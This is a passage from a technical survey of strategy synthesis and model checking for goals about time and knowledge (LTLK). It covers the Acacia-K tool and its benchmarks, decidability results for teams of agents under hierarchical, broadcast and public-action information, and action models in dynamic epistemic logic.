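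For each combination, MCK checked whether the computers decide as soon as they have the required knowledge. Several published protocols wait longer than necessary, given the information they exchange. Alpturer and colleagues then used MCK to compute the earliest correct conditions for deciding and turn them into improved protocols. They did this for small numbers of computers, and protocols that are optimal in those cases may not be for larger networks.

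Earlier studies assumed that computers send each other everything they know in every round. The memory this requires grows exponentially over time if faulty computers can behave arbitrarily. For milder failures, an optimised version still requires memory that grows quadratically. Restricting what the computers exchange makes the protocols and the model checking more practical.

### Knowledge while a system is running

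A model checker examines all plays in advance, whereas a monitor observes a single play as it happens. In lecture notes from 2026, Bollig uses knowledge formulas to state what a monitor can find out. Let e mean that an error occurs, and suppose that observer a cannot see e directly. The observer can detect every error sooner or later if the system satisfies

G (e → F K_a P e)

where P e means that e is true now or was true earlier. Bollig compares four systems. In each of them, the observer sees the signal p at every step for as long as no error occurs.

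| What the observer sees if there is an error | Does the observer find out? |
|---|---|
| p at the error and the next step, then r for ever | yes, after two steps |
| p for ever | no |
| nothing at the moment of the error, then p for ever | yes, at once |
| p for any finite time, then r for ever | yes, but with no limit on the delay |

If e is a secret instead of an error, the designer wants the opposite property, G ¬K_a P e. Bollig calls this property opacity, and only the second system has it.

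A model-checking algorithm can determine, before a system runs, whether it satisfies either formula. The monitor's task is simpler. If each position records whether an error has occurred, the monitor can keep one information set, update it after each observation, and raise an alarm once every position in the set records an error.

A monitor for a general property φ needs three verdicts: "true" if the observer knows that φ holds on the play, "false" if it knows that φ does not hold, and "unknown" otherwise. Bollig gives the example of a system that emits p for some time, then either r or e exactly once, and then p forever. The observer sees everything, and the property is that the error e never occurs. The verdict is "unknown" while only p has appeared, and becomes "false" if e appears. If r appears, the verdict becomes "true" even though the play never ends, because the observer knows that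 e cannot follow r in this system.

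## How is a winning strategy found for a single agent?

In synthesis under the informed reading, the agent's knowledge depends on which plays its strategy allows, so the algorithm has to find the strategy and work out the knowledge together. In model checking, the plays are fixed in advance, so an algorithm can work out what each agent knows without also searching for a strategy.

Van der Meyden and Vardi proved that deciding whether a single agent has a winning strategy against an environment is 2EXPTIME-complete. Their algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the arena and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL with full information, so adding hidden information and the K operator does not raise its complexity class.

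### Why a strategy tree is not enough

One can draw a strategy as an infinite tree. Each node represents a sequence of observations and is labelled with the action the strategy prescribes there, and each child adds one observation. With full information, every node corresponds to a single history, so an algorithm can test a temporal goal by following paths down the tree. With partial information, a node represents all the histories that look the same to the agent. K φ means that φ is true on every play that passes through the node, but the actions in the tree do not record whether φ is true on each of those plays.

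Van der Meyden and Vardi therefore add a knowledge set to each label. This set contains pairs (X, s), where s is a position the agent considers possible and X assigns "true" or "false" to every subformula of the goal. K φ is true at a node exactly when X assigns "true" to φ in every pair in the node's knowledge set.

A set of positions alone is not enough, because a position can have several futures. Suppose the agent in the toggle switch example toggles at every step and the goal contains K F light. After two dark observations the switch is off, so s3 is the only possible position. The light comes on later in some plays and stays off forever in others. The knowledge set therefore contains s3 twice, once with F light true and once with F light false, so K F light is false.

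Nothing so far guarantees that the labels are correct, so the tree has to meet several conditions:

- After the first observation, the knowledge set contains exactly the initial positions that fit this observation, and the goal is true in every pair.
- From each node to the next, the positions in the knowledge set are exactly those that the prescribed action can lead to and that fit the new observation.
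- Every pair describes at least one play that can continue from the node under the strategy.
- Every such play has a pair that describes it.

If a tree meets these conditions, its knowledge sets are correct and its actions form a winning strategy. Conversely, adding the true knowledge sets to any winning strategy gives such a tree.

### Testing for a winning strategy with a tree automaton

A tree automaton is a finite-state device that reads an infinite labelled tree from the root downwards. At each node, its current state and the label determine which states it can send to the children. It accepts the tree if the resulting infinite paths of states meet a fixed condition. Van der Meyden and Vardi build an automaton for each requirement on the labels and combine them into one that accepts exactly the correctly labelled trees. The agent can win if and only if this automaton accepts at least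 one tree. Algorithms for this check, called the emptiness test, already existed.

To check that every play has a matching pair, Van der Meyden and Vardi first build an automaton that searches for a play without one. They then swap "and" with "or" in its rules and reverse its acceptance condition, which gives an automaton that accepts a tree exactly when every play has a matching pair. This works for alternating automata, which can both choose between moves and split into several copies. Their emptiness test, however, needs an automaton that sends only one copy to each child, and converting an alternating automaton to this form can make it exponentially larger.

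When the automaton accepts some tree, the test also produces a tree that a finite machine can generate. So if the agent can win, it can win using a program with finitely many memory states, even though K is defined for an agent that remembers every observation.

### What the program itself can tell

A program can satisfy a goal about knowledge without storing that knowledge. For example, a program that wins by toggling the switch at every step needs only one memory state, so its memory does not record whether the switch is on or off.

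This is acceptable if the designer cares only about the program's behaviour. Van der Meyden and Vardi contrast it with a controller for a nuclear reactor that must know when radiation reaches a critical level, so that the operator can be told. For such cases, they give the agent extra actions for announcing what it knows, and add this requirement for each relevant fact φ:

G (K φ ↔ X said_Kφ)

The agent must announce that it knows φ exactly when it knows φ. A finite program can do this only if its memory states distinguish the moments when the agent knows φ from those when it doesn't.

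### Replacing knowledge with claims

Van der Meyden and Vardi's algorithm is difficult to turn into a practical tool. Its conversion of alternating automata relies on determinisation, which replaces an automaton that may have many runs on the same input with one that has a single run. Safra's method and similar determinisation methods are notoriously hard to implement efficiently. In 2005, Kupferman and Vardi showed how to avoid Safra's method in synthesis from LTL. Bozianu and colleagues extended this "Safraless" approach to goals in which every K is under an even number of negations (possibly zero), where φ → ψ counts as ¬φ ∨ ψ.

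Their method first removes K from the formula. It replaces every innermost subformula K γ with a new proposition, and repeats this until no K is left. The goal of the toggle switch, G (K on ∨ K ¬on), needs one round and becomes G (k_on ∨ k_off). A nested formula needs more:

| Round | Formula | New proposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | K F K on | none |
| 1 | K F k₁ | k₁ stands for K on |
| 2 | k₂ | k₂ stands for K F k₁ |

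The new propositions are the agent's claims, as in van der Meyden and Wilke's reduction of knowledge goals to LTL. At each step, the strategy chooses an action and a set of claims. The agent could satisfy the new LTL formula by claiming to know everything, so the method must also check that the claims are true.

### Following the information sets

The next step is to translate the LTL formula into a universal co-Büchi automaton, which reads a play. "Universal" means that the automaton may have several runs on the same play and all of them must succeed. "Co-Büchi" means that a run succeeds if it visits the states marked as bad only finitely often. For F light, the automaton needs a bad state, where it waits for the light to come on, and a good state, which it enters when the light comes on and never leaves. It visits the bad state infinitely often exactly when the light never comes on. The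 automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula.

From this automaton, Bozianu and colleagues build a tree automaton that reads a strategy. Its states are pairs (q, I), where q is a state of the automaton for plays and I is a set of positions that the agent considers possible. Bozianu and colleagues update I as in model checking, except that they count only the moves that the agent's own action a allows, as the informed reading requires. After the observation o, the new set is

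post_a(I, o) = {s ∈ o : action a can lead from some position in I to s}

where o stands for the set of positions that give this observation. In the toggle switch example, the agent starts with the set {s1, s2}, and its first action has these effects:

| First action | Next observation | New set | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| toggle | dark | {s3} | k_off |
| toggle | light | empty, because this cannot happen | none needed |
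| do nothing | light | {s1} | k_on |
| do nothing | dark | {s2, s3} | neither |

The formula G (k_on ∨ k_off) requires the agent to claim k_on or k_off at every step. In the last row, k_on is false in s3 and k_off is false in s2, so the agent cannot win if it starts by doing nothing. If it toggles instead, it can claim k_off, and if it then does nothing, the set stays {s3} and the claim stays true.

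Positions in the same information set can have different hidden labels, which may send the automaton for plays into different states. The tree automaton then splits into copies, each tracking only the positions that could have led to its state. Together the copies cover the whole information set. All of them must accept, so the tree automaton accepts a strategy only if the formula holds on every play that the strategy allows.

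### Checking the claims

Whenever the strategy contains the claim k_γ, the tree automaton starts another copy, which tests γ from every position in the current set and along every continuation that the strategy allows. If claims are nested, the method adds these tests in layers, from the outermost K inwards. The first automaton also accepts strategies with false claims. Each layer rejects more of these strategies, until the automaton accepts exactly the winning ones.

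The same technique cannot test ¬K γ. The automaton would have to find at least one play that the agent considers possible and on which γ is false. Its copies must all succeed, so they can test that something is true on every play, but they cannot search for a single exception. Bozianu and colleagues note that testing ¬K γ would require complementing the automaton, which would bring back the kind of construction they want to avoid. The absence of a claim that the agent knows γ does not establish ¬K γ, because the agent may know γ without claiming it.

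The restriction rules out secrecy goals and many goals unrelated to secrecy. For example, it excludes G (K received → ack), because K is to the left of the arrow and therefore counts as negated. For the same reason, it excludes a rule that van der Meyden and Vardi take from robotics research, which requires a robot with an unreliable position sensor to stop as soon as it knows that it is in the target area. Their algorithm covers all these goals but is harder to implement.

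### From the automaton to a safety game

The last step is to decide whether the tree automaton accepts any strategy. A finite part of a play never shows whether the visits to bad states will stop, so Bozianu and colleagues replace "finitely many visits" with "at most b visits" for a fixed number b. For the goal F light, this replaces "eventually" with a deadline.

A large enough b does not exclude any goal that the agent can achieve. Suppose the automaton has n states and accepts a strategy with m memory states. If a bad state lay on a loop in the combined system, some run could visit it infinitely often. There is no such loop, so the number of visits is limited, and 2nm is a safe bound. Earlier work had shown that an automaton of this kind that accepts any strategy accepts one with at most 2n(n!)² memory states. Putting this number in place of m gives

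B = 4n²(n!)²

and the agent can win if and only if it can win with at most B visits on each path.

With a fixed b, the problem becomes a safety game, which the agent wins by avoiding unsafe positions forever. A position records the current states of the copies of the tree automaton and, for each state, the information set that goes with it and the largest number of visits to bad states on any run leading there. A position is unsafe if any of these counts exceeds b. The agent chooses an action and its claims, and the environment chooses the next observation. Nothing in this game is hidden from the agent, because each position already includes the agent's uncertainty.

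An algorithm can solve the game by starting with all safe positions and repeatedly removing those from which the environment can force play out of the remaining set, whatever the agent does. When no more can be removed, the agent can win from every position left.

The number of positions can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so listing them all is rarely practical. But if the agent can win when it considers s2 and s3 possible, the same strategy also wins when it considers only s2 possible. Likewise, if it can win with certain counts, it can win with lower ones. The algorithm therefore stores only the largest positions in each set and treats everything below them as included. Such a collection, in which no member lies below another, is called an antichain. Antichains often save a lot of memory, but they do not improve the worst case.

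### Tests of Acacia-K

Bozianu and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called Acacia-K, which they describe as the first for synthesis from goals about time and knowledge. It extends Acacia+, which Bohy, Bruyère and colleagues presented in *Acacia+, a Tool for LTL Synthesis*. Both tools use safety games and antichains. The user supplies a formula, an arena and a list of the facts the agent can see. Acacia-K starts with a small value of b and increases it until it finds a winning strategy. Small values were enough in every example it solved.

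For the toggle switch, Acacia-K built a tree automaton with 31 states and found the strategy "toggle once, then do nothing" in 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

The second example is a game with three coins on a table. The agent cannot see the coins, but it is told how many show heads. In each round it chooses a coin, and the environment turns that coin over. The agent has to reach a position where all three coins show heads, and must never reach one where all show tails. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ mean that the coins show heads, the goal is

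K F (c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃) ∧ G K (c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ c₃)

When two coins show heads at the start, the agent can find the coin showing tails by trial and error. It turns over the first coin. If this gives three heads, it has succeeded. Otherwise only one coin now shows heads, so the agent turns the first coin back and tries the second, and then the third. It needs at most five turns. Afterwards it keeps turning over the same coin, so the number of heads alternates between two and three. If only one coin shows heads at the start, no strategy wins, because the agent's first choice may be that coin. Acacia-K built an automaton with 79 states for this game and found a strategy with 10 memory states in 3.9 seconds.

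The coin game tests how the tool handles hidden information, but the two K operators in the goal don't change which strategies win. If a formula is true on every outcome of a strategy, the agent knows it on every outcome.

K does matter in the third example, a puzzle about prisoners in separate cells. A guard takes them one at a time, in any order, to a room with a light, initially off, that they can switch on or off. Every prisoner visits the room infinitely often, and any prisoner may stop the game. If all of them have visited the room by then, they go free; otherwise they stay in prison forever. They can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate later. Whoever stops the game has to know that everyone has visited the room, whereas a goal without K would require only that everyone has visited it.

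In the usual solution, one prisoner counts. Each of the others turns on the light the first time they find it off, and otherwise leaves it alone. The counter turns it off whenever it is on. Once the counter has turned it off n − 1 times, all n prisoners must have visited.

Acacia-K allows only one agent, so Bozianu and colleagues built the behaviour of the other prisoners into the arena. The tool then had to find only the counter's strategy. The goal was that if every prisoner keeps visiting the room, the counter eventually knows that all the others have switched the light on. The tool found the usual solution for three, four and five prisoners.

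| Prisoners | Positions in the arena | States of the automaton | Memory states of the strategy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 144 | 12 | 1.87 s |
| 4 | 53 | 447 | 16 | 13.2 s |
| 5 | 129 | 1,310 | 20 | 553 s |
| 6 | 305 | 3,633 | none found | over one hour |

Each additional prisoner adds only four memory states to the strategy but makes the automaton about three times as large. With five prisoners, building the automaton took 199 of the 553 seconds. With six, it took 6,082 seconds, more than an hour. So the tool can reach its limits even when the strategy is short and simple.

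### Goals that the agent cannot achieve

Acacia-K is much less useful when no winning strategy exists. An agent that loses the safety game for some b may still win it for a larger b, so the tool can rule out a strategy only by raising b to B. For an automaton with 31 states, like the one for the toggle switch, B has 72 digits. As the tool runs on without an answer, a designer therefore cannot tell whether the goal is impossible or the tool needs more time to find a strategy. Bozianu and colleagues left a better test for impossible goals to future work.

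With full information, a tool could search for winning strategies for the agent and the environment at the same time. This does not work directly in the original game when information is partial, because it is possible that neither has a winning strategy.

### Newer tools

Condurache (2018), in *Experimental Evaluation of Acacia-K*, returned to the tool four years after its release. More recent work on tools mostly addresses related problems. *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) and Alon and colleagues study synthesis with hidden inputs for LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences, which has no K operator. Finite sequences make the problem simpler because the goal has either been met or not when the sequence ends, so there is no need to count visits to bad states. Alon and colleagues build the game while solving it.

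The model checker MCK can synthesise part of a program from conditions about knowledge. As Alpturer and colleagues explain, the user writes the agents' programs but leaves placeholders for some of the conditions. MCK fills each placeholder with a condition on the variables the agent stores, so that the agent acts exactly when it has the required knowledge. This task is narrower than Acacia-K's, because the user has already decided which knowledge should trigger which action. But MCK allows several agents, and it handles rules such as "acknowledge when you know that the message has arrived", which Acacia-K cannot.

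A knowledge-based program has instructions of the form "if you know φ, do a". Van der Meyden and Vardi show that, for a single agent with perfect recall, their algorithm can find an ordinary program that implements a knowledge-based program, if such an ordinary program exists. There may be several such programs or none. For example, suppose that a lamp is off, that only the agent can switch it on, and that it then stays on. No program can follow the instruction "if you know that the lamp will never be on, switch it on; otherwise do nothing". If the agent never switches the lamp on, it knows that the lamp will never be on, so it should have switched it on. If it switches the lamp on at some moment, it knows at that moment that the lamp will be on, so it should have done nothing.

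## When can strategies be found for a team of agents?

For a single agent, van der Meyden and Vardi's algorithm finds a winning strategy for any LTLK goal or shows that none exists. No algorithm can do this for two agents that observe different things, even if the goal does not use K and is just an LTL formula. Pnueli and Rosner proved this in 1990, using ideas from Peterson and Reif's 1979 work on games with several players. Restrictions on the arena or the goal can make the problem decidable. For LTLK goals, decidability can also depend on whether K has the informed reading, which assumes that agents know the strategies in use, or the uninformed one.

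### Two agents with different views

*Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) explains the proof step by step. The proof takes a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with unlimited memory, and constructs an arena and an LTL goal that the team can achieve if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, so none can decide whether the team can win.

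Let C₁, C₂, C₃, … be the successive configurations of M, each a complete snapshot of its memory and state. In the arena, the environment sends start signals to agents 1 and 2, and neither agent sees the other's signals or outputs. After each signal, an agent prints a configuration, one symbol per step, and then prints blanks until its next signal. The first configuration it prints must be C₁. The rest of the goal must force each agent to print C_k after its k-th signal.

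LTL cannot directly compare a configuration with the one the same agent printed before it, because configurations can become arbitrarily long. But it can compare two configurations that the agents print at the same time, since one step of M changes only a few neighbouring symbols. The goal therefore contains a condition for every moment at which both agents receive a signal:

| Signals received, including this one | Condition |
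|---|---|
| equally many | both agents print the same configuration |
| agent 1 has one more | agent 1 prints the successor of agent 2's configuration |
| agent 2 has one more | agent 2 prints the successor of agent 1's configuration |

The agents have to meet these conditions only if the environment keeps the two counts within one of each other, so a finite arena can record which agent is ahead.

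Suppose that both agents always print C_k after their k-th signal, and agent 1 now receives signal k + 1. If agent 2 is receiving its k-th signal at the same moment, it will print C_k, and agent 1 must print C_(k+1). Agent 1 cannot tell whether this is the case, so it must print C_(k+1) either way. The same argument applies to agent 2, so both agents, starting from C₁, have to print the entire computation of M. The last condition requires an agent that keeps receiving signals to eventually print a halting configuration, which is possible only if M halts.

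Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2017) note in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* that the problem is undecidable for two agents against a third, even when the only goal allowed is one as simple as G p.

Finkbeiner and Schewe later found exactly which networks with fixed channels cause this difficulty. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) recounts their result that LTL synthesis is decidable for a network exactly when the network has no information fork. Roughly, this means that no two agents receive information from the environment that stays hidden from each other. For other networks, a designer can use bounded synthesis, which searches for programs up to a fixed size and raises the limit if it finds none. It succeeds if finite programs exist and runs forever if they don't.

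### Hierarchical information

Information is hierarchical if the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. Two positions that look the same to one agent then also look the same to every agent after it. Van der Meyden and Wilke give the example of three agents cleared to read top-secret, secret and unclassified documents respectively, where each clearance includes the lower ones.

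They prove that LTL synthesis is decidable for such arenas, adapting Pnueli and Rosner's proof for pipelines, in which each agent sends messages only to the next one. The algorithm eliminates the agents one at a time, starting with the best informed:

1. It first lets agent 1 choose everyone's actions. A strategy is then a tree that assigns a joint action to each sequence of agent 1's observations. A tree automaton accepts exactly the trees that guarantee the goal.
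2. Some of these trees use information that agent 2 does not have to choose agent 2's actions. The algorithm therefore builds a second automaton, which reads a tree based on agent 2's observations. This tree contains the actions of every agent except agent 1. The automaton accepts it if agent 1 has a strategy that completes it to a tree the first automaton accepts.
3. It repeats the second step until only the last agent's tree is left. The team can win exactly if the final automaton accepts some tree.

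The second step depends on the hierarchy. Agent 1's observations determine agent 2's, so each node of agent 1's tree corresponds to a single node of agent 2's tree. But many nodes of agent 1's tree may correspond to the same node of agent 2's, and their number can grow without limit as play continues, so the second automaton cannot guess a separate action of agent 1 for each of them.

Van der Meyden and Wilke solve this by treating the completion of the tree as a game. One player chooses agent 1's actions and the moves of the first automaton, and the other chooses agent 1's observations. If the first player can win, it can win with a fixed number k of memory states. The second automaton therefore needs to guess only k entries at each node, one for each memory state.

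Each elimination can make the automaton exponentially larger, so the bound on the running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of agents. Peterson and Reif had already shown in 1979 that hierarchical games are decidable, with nonelementary complexity.

### One agent that sees everything and one that sees nothing

Van der Meyden and Vardi conjectured that synthesis might also be decidable for LTLK goals when information is hierarchical. Van der Meyden and Wilke refuted this by showing that, under the informed reading, LTLK synthesis is undecidable even for two agents, where agent A sees every position in full and agent B observes only the passing of time.

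B cannot distinguish histories of the same length, so K_B φ is true at moment m exactly when φ is true at moment m of every outcome. Likewise, ¬K_B ¬p is true at moment m when p is true at moment m of at least one outcome. A goal that contains K_B can therefore depend on several branches of A's strategy at once, whereas an LTL goal applies to each outcome separately.

In the single-agent algorithm, the number of histories in an information set that lead to the same position does not matter, because the agent must act the same way after all of them. But A can act differently after two histories that end in the same position, since it remembers how they differed. A's strategy therefore affects how many histories of a given length end in each position. These numbers have no upper limit, so they can encode unbounded information even though the arena is finite.

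Van der Meyden and Wilke use them to simulate a counter machine, a program with finitely many states and several counters that hold whole numbers. One type of command adds 1 to a counter. The other subtracts 1 if the counter is positive and moves to a different state if it is zero. A counter's value is the number of histories that end in a position c reserved for it, and one more history records the machine's state. The table shows a machine with one counter that starts at 2, leaving out histories that A or the environment has discarded.

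| Moment | State of the machine | Histories that store the counter | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not started | none | the environment creates one more |
| 1 | not started | 1 waiting | the environment creates one more |
| 2 | not started | 2 waiting | B starts the machine |
| 3 | initial state | 2 in c | A chooses a command that subtracts 1 |
| 4 | carrying out the command | 2 in c | A removes one of them |
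| 5 | next state | 1 in c | the machine continues |

Another history arises because the environment can choose between two moves, one that continues the original history and one that adds to the counter. The command that adds 1 works in the same way. B sets the starting value by deciding when the machine starts. Because B is blind, it has to start the machine at the same moment in every outcome.

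A chooses which branch the machine takes when it tests for zero, so the goal has to prevent A from choosing the wrong one. If K_B ¬c is true, no history ends in c, and the machine must take the branch for zero. Otherwise, the machine must take the other branch and A must remove at least one history from c. The goal also requires the machine to start eventually and never enter a forbidden state.

K_B can express whether there are no histories of a given kind or at least one, but not how many there are. A can therefore remove more histories than the command allows, which makes the counters lossy: their values may drop at any time. The proof still works because Richard Mayr had shown that no algorithm can decide whether a lossy counter machine has an infinite run from some starting value of one counter, and the same is true if the run has to avoid a forbidden state. A and B can achieve the goal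 if and only if such a run exists.

The problem remains undecidable even if the modeller fixes B's strategy in advance and the goal contains no knowledge operator except K_B. The only task then is to find a strategy for an agent that sees everything.

### The same hierarchy under the uninformed reading

Under the uninformed reading, B's knowledge does not change when A removes a history from the counter, so the goal can no longer express conditions on the counter.

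Puchala sketched a proof that LTLK synthesis with this reading is decidable on hierarchical arenas in *Asynchronous Omega-Regular Games with Partial Information* (2010). *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* gives a full proof, which combines tree automata with the k-trees from model checking. Under this reading, the truth of K_a φ after a given history does not depend on the strategies, so an algorithm can compute it before searching for strategies. It can then treat K_a φ as a label, which leaves a purely temporal goal. The agents do not see these labels, so the hierarchy stays intact and the algorithm can eliminate the agents one by one.

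The proof also covers a richer language than LTLK, with goals such as "agent a knows that p can still become true". The model-checking problem solved as part of the proof has nonelementary complexity.

A designer cannot choose the uninformed reading just because it has an algorithm, since the two readings describe different goals.

### Broadcast arenas

Van der Meyden and Vardi also suggested that synthesis might be decidable when agents communicate only by broadcast, and van der Meyden and Wilke proved that it is. In a broadcast arena, each agent has a private state that only it can see and only its actions can change. Everything else belongs to a shared state, and all agents make the same observation of it. Examples include computers that communicate over a shared bus and the games bridge and Battleships.

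Under the informed reading, the proof turns the team into a single agent. It first shows that agents receive no new private information after the start. An agent's strategy determines its actions, and only those actions change its private state, so the agent can work out its current private state from its initial one and the shared observations. Similarly, a bridge player who remembers the hand she was dealt and the cards she has played knows which cards she still holds without looking at them.

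The agents then differ only in their initial private states. Van der Meyden and Wilke replace the agents with a coordinator that sees the shared observations but none of the private states. At each step it gives every agent a conditional instruction, such as "play a if your initial state was x, and b if it was y". With two agents, each with two possible initial states and two actions, there are 2² = 4 instructions per agent and 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. The number of instructions grows exponentially with the number of initial private states.

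The goal has to change as well. If init_i,x means that agent i started in private state x, and K_c describes the coordinator's knowledge, then K_i φ becomes

⋀_x (init_i,x → K_c (init_i,x → φ))

An agent that started in state x knows φ if and only if the coordinator would know φ after learning that the agent started in x. The single-agent algorithm can then decide whether the coordinator has a winning strategy.

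This method fails if the environment can give the agents new private inputs during play. A goal could then require all broadcasts to be uninformative, which would leave two agents with separate inputs, as in Pnueli and Rosner's proof.

### Public actions

Belardinelli and colleagues study arenas in which every agent sees every action, including its opponents' actions. Formally, if two positions look the same to an agent and different joint actions occur in them, the resulting positions look different to that agent. Examples include poker, auctions and systems in which agents read and write a public database.

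In such an arena, agents can be uncertain only about where play began. Two histories look the same to an agent only if they contain the same sequence of actions, so an agent never considers more histories possible than there are initial positions. In contrast, the number of histories that the blind agent above considers possible grows without limit.

An algorithm can therefore record, for each initial position, where the actions so far would have led. It also records which of these histories each agent still can't distinguish from the actual one. This information is enough to evaluate knowledge about other agents' knowledge, and even common and distributed knowledge, so the algorithm doesn't need nested sets.

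A strategy becomes a tree with one node for each sequence of actions. Each node contains a table that assigns an action to every initial position. A tree automaton can check whether the strategy is uniform, meaning that each table gives the same action for any two initial positions that the agent cannot yet tell apart.

Belardinelli and colleagues prove that model checking a richer logic, whose formulas can refer to strategies, is 2EXPTIME-complete on these arenas. LTLK synthesis is a special case, so their algorithm solves it, in doubly exponential time when the number of agents is fixed. Synthesis is already 2EXPTIME-hard for LTL with full information. Their result also covers subjective winning, where the strategies must succeed from every start that a team member considers possible.

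Neither the class of public-action arenas nor the class of broadcast arenas contains the other. When a player openly looks at another player's card, everyone sees the action, but only the player who looks learns what the card is. Public-action arenas allow this move, but broadcast arenas do not, because in them a player's private state cannot depend on another player's cards. Broadcast arenas do allow a player to rearrange private objects in secret, which public-action arenas rule out.

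Belardinelli and colleagues define K with the uninformed reading, but one of their examples works only under the informed reading. In that example, several children may have mud on their foreheads, and each sees every forehead except its own. Their father sees all of them and can make one of two public announcements at each step. According to the paper, the father can ensure that every child learns whether it is muddy by using his announcement at step i to signal whether child i is muddy.

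This code works if the children know the father's strategy. But under the paper's definition, the arena allows the father to make either announcement whatever he sees. So every history has a counterpart with the same announcements in which only child i's forehead is different. Child i cannot tell the two histories apart, so it never learns whether it is muddy. The theorem does not depend on this example. But the paper also presents van der Meyden and Wilke's synthesis problem as a special case of its own, and for the same reason this is correct only for the uninformed version of that problem.

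### Goals that require knowledge but never ignorance

The undecidability proof for A and B needs a goal that can express both that B knows something and that B does not. Van der Meyden and Wilke call a formula positive if every K in it is under an even number of negations. For positive goals under the informed reading, they use the claims described earlier to reduce LTLK synthesis to LTL synthesis.

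Each agent makes its claims together with its action, and the next position records them without showing them to the agents. The new goal replaces each outermost K_i φ with X claim_i,φ and adds a condition for every claim:

G (X claim_i,φ → φ′)

Here φ′ is φ after the same replacement. The operator X is needed because a claim appears in the arena only one step after the agent makes it.

In the High and Low example, the goal is F (K_L p ∨ K_L ¬p). If yes and no stand for Low's claims to know p and ¬p, the new goal is

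F (X yes ∨ X no) ∧ G (X yes → p) ∧ G (X no → ¬p)

Low must eventually answer "yes" or "no" and must never give a wrong answer. Low can never safely answer on plays where the faulty light described earlier stays dark.

The reduction does not change what the agents observe, so a hierarchical arena remains hierarchical. Because High sees everything that Low sees, the elimination algorithm can decide whether a reliable leak is possible. More generally, synthesis for positive LTLK goals is decidable on every hierarchical arena.

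The patrol goal is positive, so the reduction would cover it if drone 1 also received everything drone 2 observes. The reduction does not apply to goals that are not positive, such as secrecy goals and the acknowledgement rule. It also does not help when agents have incomparable views, because the resulting LTL problem may be undecidable.

### Changing hierarchies and unreliable messages

Strategies can sometimes be found without a fixed order among the agents. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* identifies a decidable class of games in which information can flow in any direction, provided that the players keep regaining common knowledge of the actual position on every play. An algorithm can check whether a game meets this condition. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard proved in 2015 that synthesis is also decidable for finite games in which the order of the players changes during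 play, if the goal depends only on signals that all players observe.

In a network that loses messages, the agents may not know which of them is better informed. Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study two agents that exchange messages in rounds in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*. LTL synthesis is undecidable in this setting, even though each message contains everything the sender has seen and at least one of the two messages arrives in every round.

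The difficulty is that a sender may not find out whether its message arrived. There are three possibilities in each round:

| What arrives | Agent 1 receives a message | Agent 2 receives a message |
|---|---|---|
| only agent 1's message | no | yes |
| both messages | yes | yes |
| only agent 2's message | yes | no |

Agent 2 cannot tell the first possibility from the second, and agent 1 cannot tell the second from the third, so the three form a chain in which neighbours look the same to one of the agents. After r rounds, the chain contains 3^r histories. An agent must produce the same output after histories it cannot tell apart, so conditions on individual plays can constrain the entire chain.

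This proof stores a machine's counters across many histories, as van der Meyden and Wilke's proof does, but the goal here needs no knowledge operator. A counter has the value c if a fraction 3^(−c) of the histories carry a certain mark. The chain becomes three times as long in each round, so the counter goes up by 1 if the number of marked histories stays the same.

An earlier study from 2022 assumed that both agents always learn which messages arrived. Under that assumption, synthesis is decidable if the number of consecutive rounds without a delivery is bounded. The guarantee of one message per round is therefore enough for decidability with acknowledgements, but not without them.

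Bollig and colleagues also determine which restrictions on message loss make the problem decidable, among all those a finite automaton can describe. The problem is decidable exactly when the agents can repeatedly agree on a common value (consensus) within a fixed number of rounds. For example, if agent 1's messages always arrive, both agents can adopt agent 1's value after one round. The information is hierarchical in this case, because agent 2 always knows everything agent 1 knew when agent 1 sent its last message. The criterion also covers networks with no fixed order between the agents, where one agent catches up with the other after a delay and the roles may later change. The main theorems have machine-checked proofs.

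These results concern LTL goals. The undecidability carries over to LTLK, which contains LTL, but the decidability does not automatically do so.

### Results by restriction

| Restriction on the arena | Goal | Reading of K | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| one agent against an environment | LTLK | informed | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| none, two or more agents | LTL | no K | undecidable |
| hierarchical information | LTL | no K | decidable, nonelementary |
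| hierarchical information | LTLK | informed | undecidable, even with one all-seeing and one blind agent |
| hierarchical information | positive LTLK | informed | decidable |
| hierarchical information | LTLK | uninformed | decidable |
| broadcast | LTLK | informed | decidable |
| public actions | LTLK | uninformed | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| two agents with unreliable messages | LTL | no K | decidable exactly if consensus is repeatedly solvable in bounded time |

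## How can a game be described by what each action reveals?

The algorithms for teams take the arena as a graph that lists every position, move and observation relation. Such graphs quickly become too large to write by hand. Even the small patrol has 216 positions, and adding one kind of action could change the moves from most of them.

Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) gives a shorter description. The modeller describes the starting situation and, for each action, when it is possible, which facts it changes, and which other actions each agent can tell it apart from. A fixed rule then generates the positions of the game. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) used such descriptions to define games in which a team has to reach some situation once. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) extended these games to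 LTLK goals, with the uninformed reading of K.

### Epistemic models and action models

An epistemic model describes what the agents know at one moment. It is a model of epistemic logic without time, consisting of a finite set W of situations, here called worlds, a relation ≈_a for each agent a, and labels for the basic facts.

An action model describes actions in a similar way:

| Component | Meaning |
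|---|---|
| A | a finite set of actions |
| ≈_a | for each agent a, which actions look the same to a |
| pre(α) | the precondition of α, a formula that must be true for α to happen; it may contain K |
| post(α, p) | the postcondition of α for p, a formula without K; p is true after α exactly if this formula was true before |

The update product combines the two models into a new epistemic model, which describes the situation after one action. Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced it in 1998. It has three rules:

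- The new worlds are the pairs (w, α) for which pre(α) is true in w.
- Agent a cannot tell (w, α) from (w′, α′) if it could not tell w from w′ and cannot tell α from α′.
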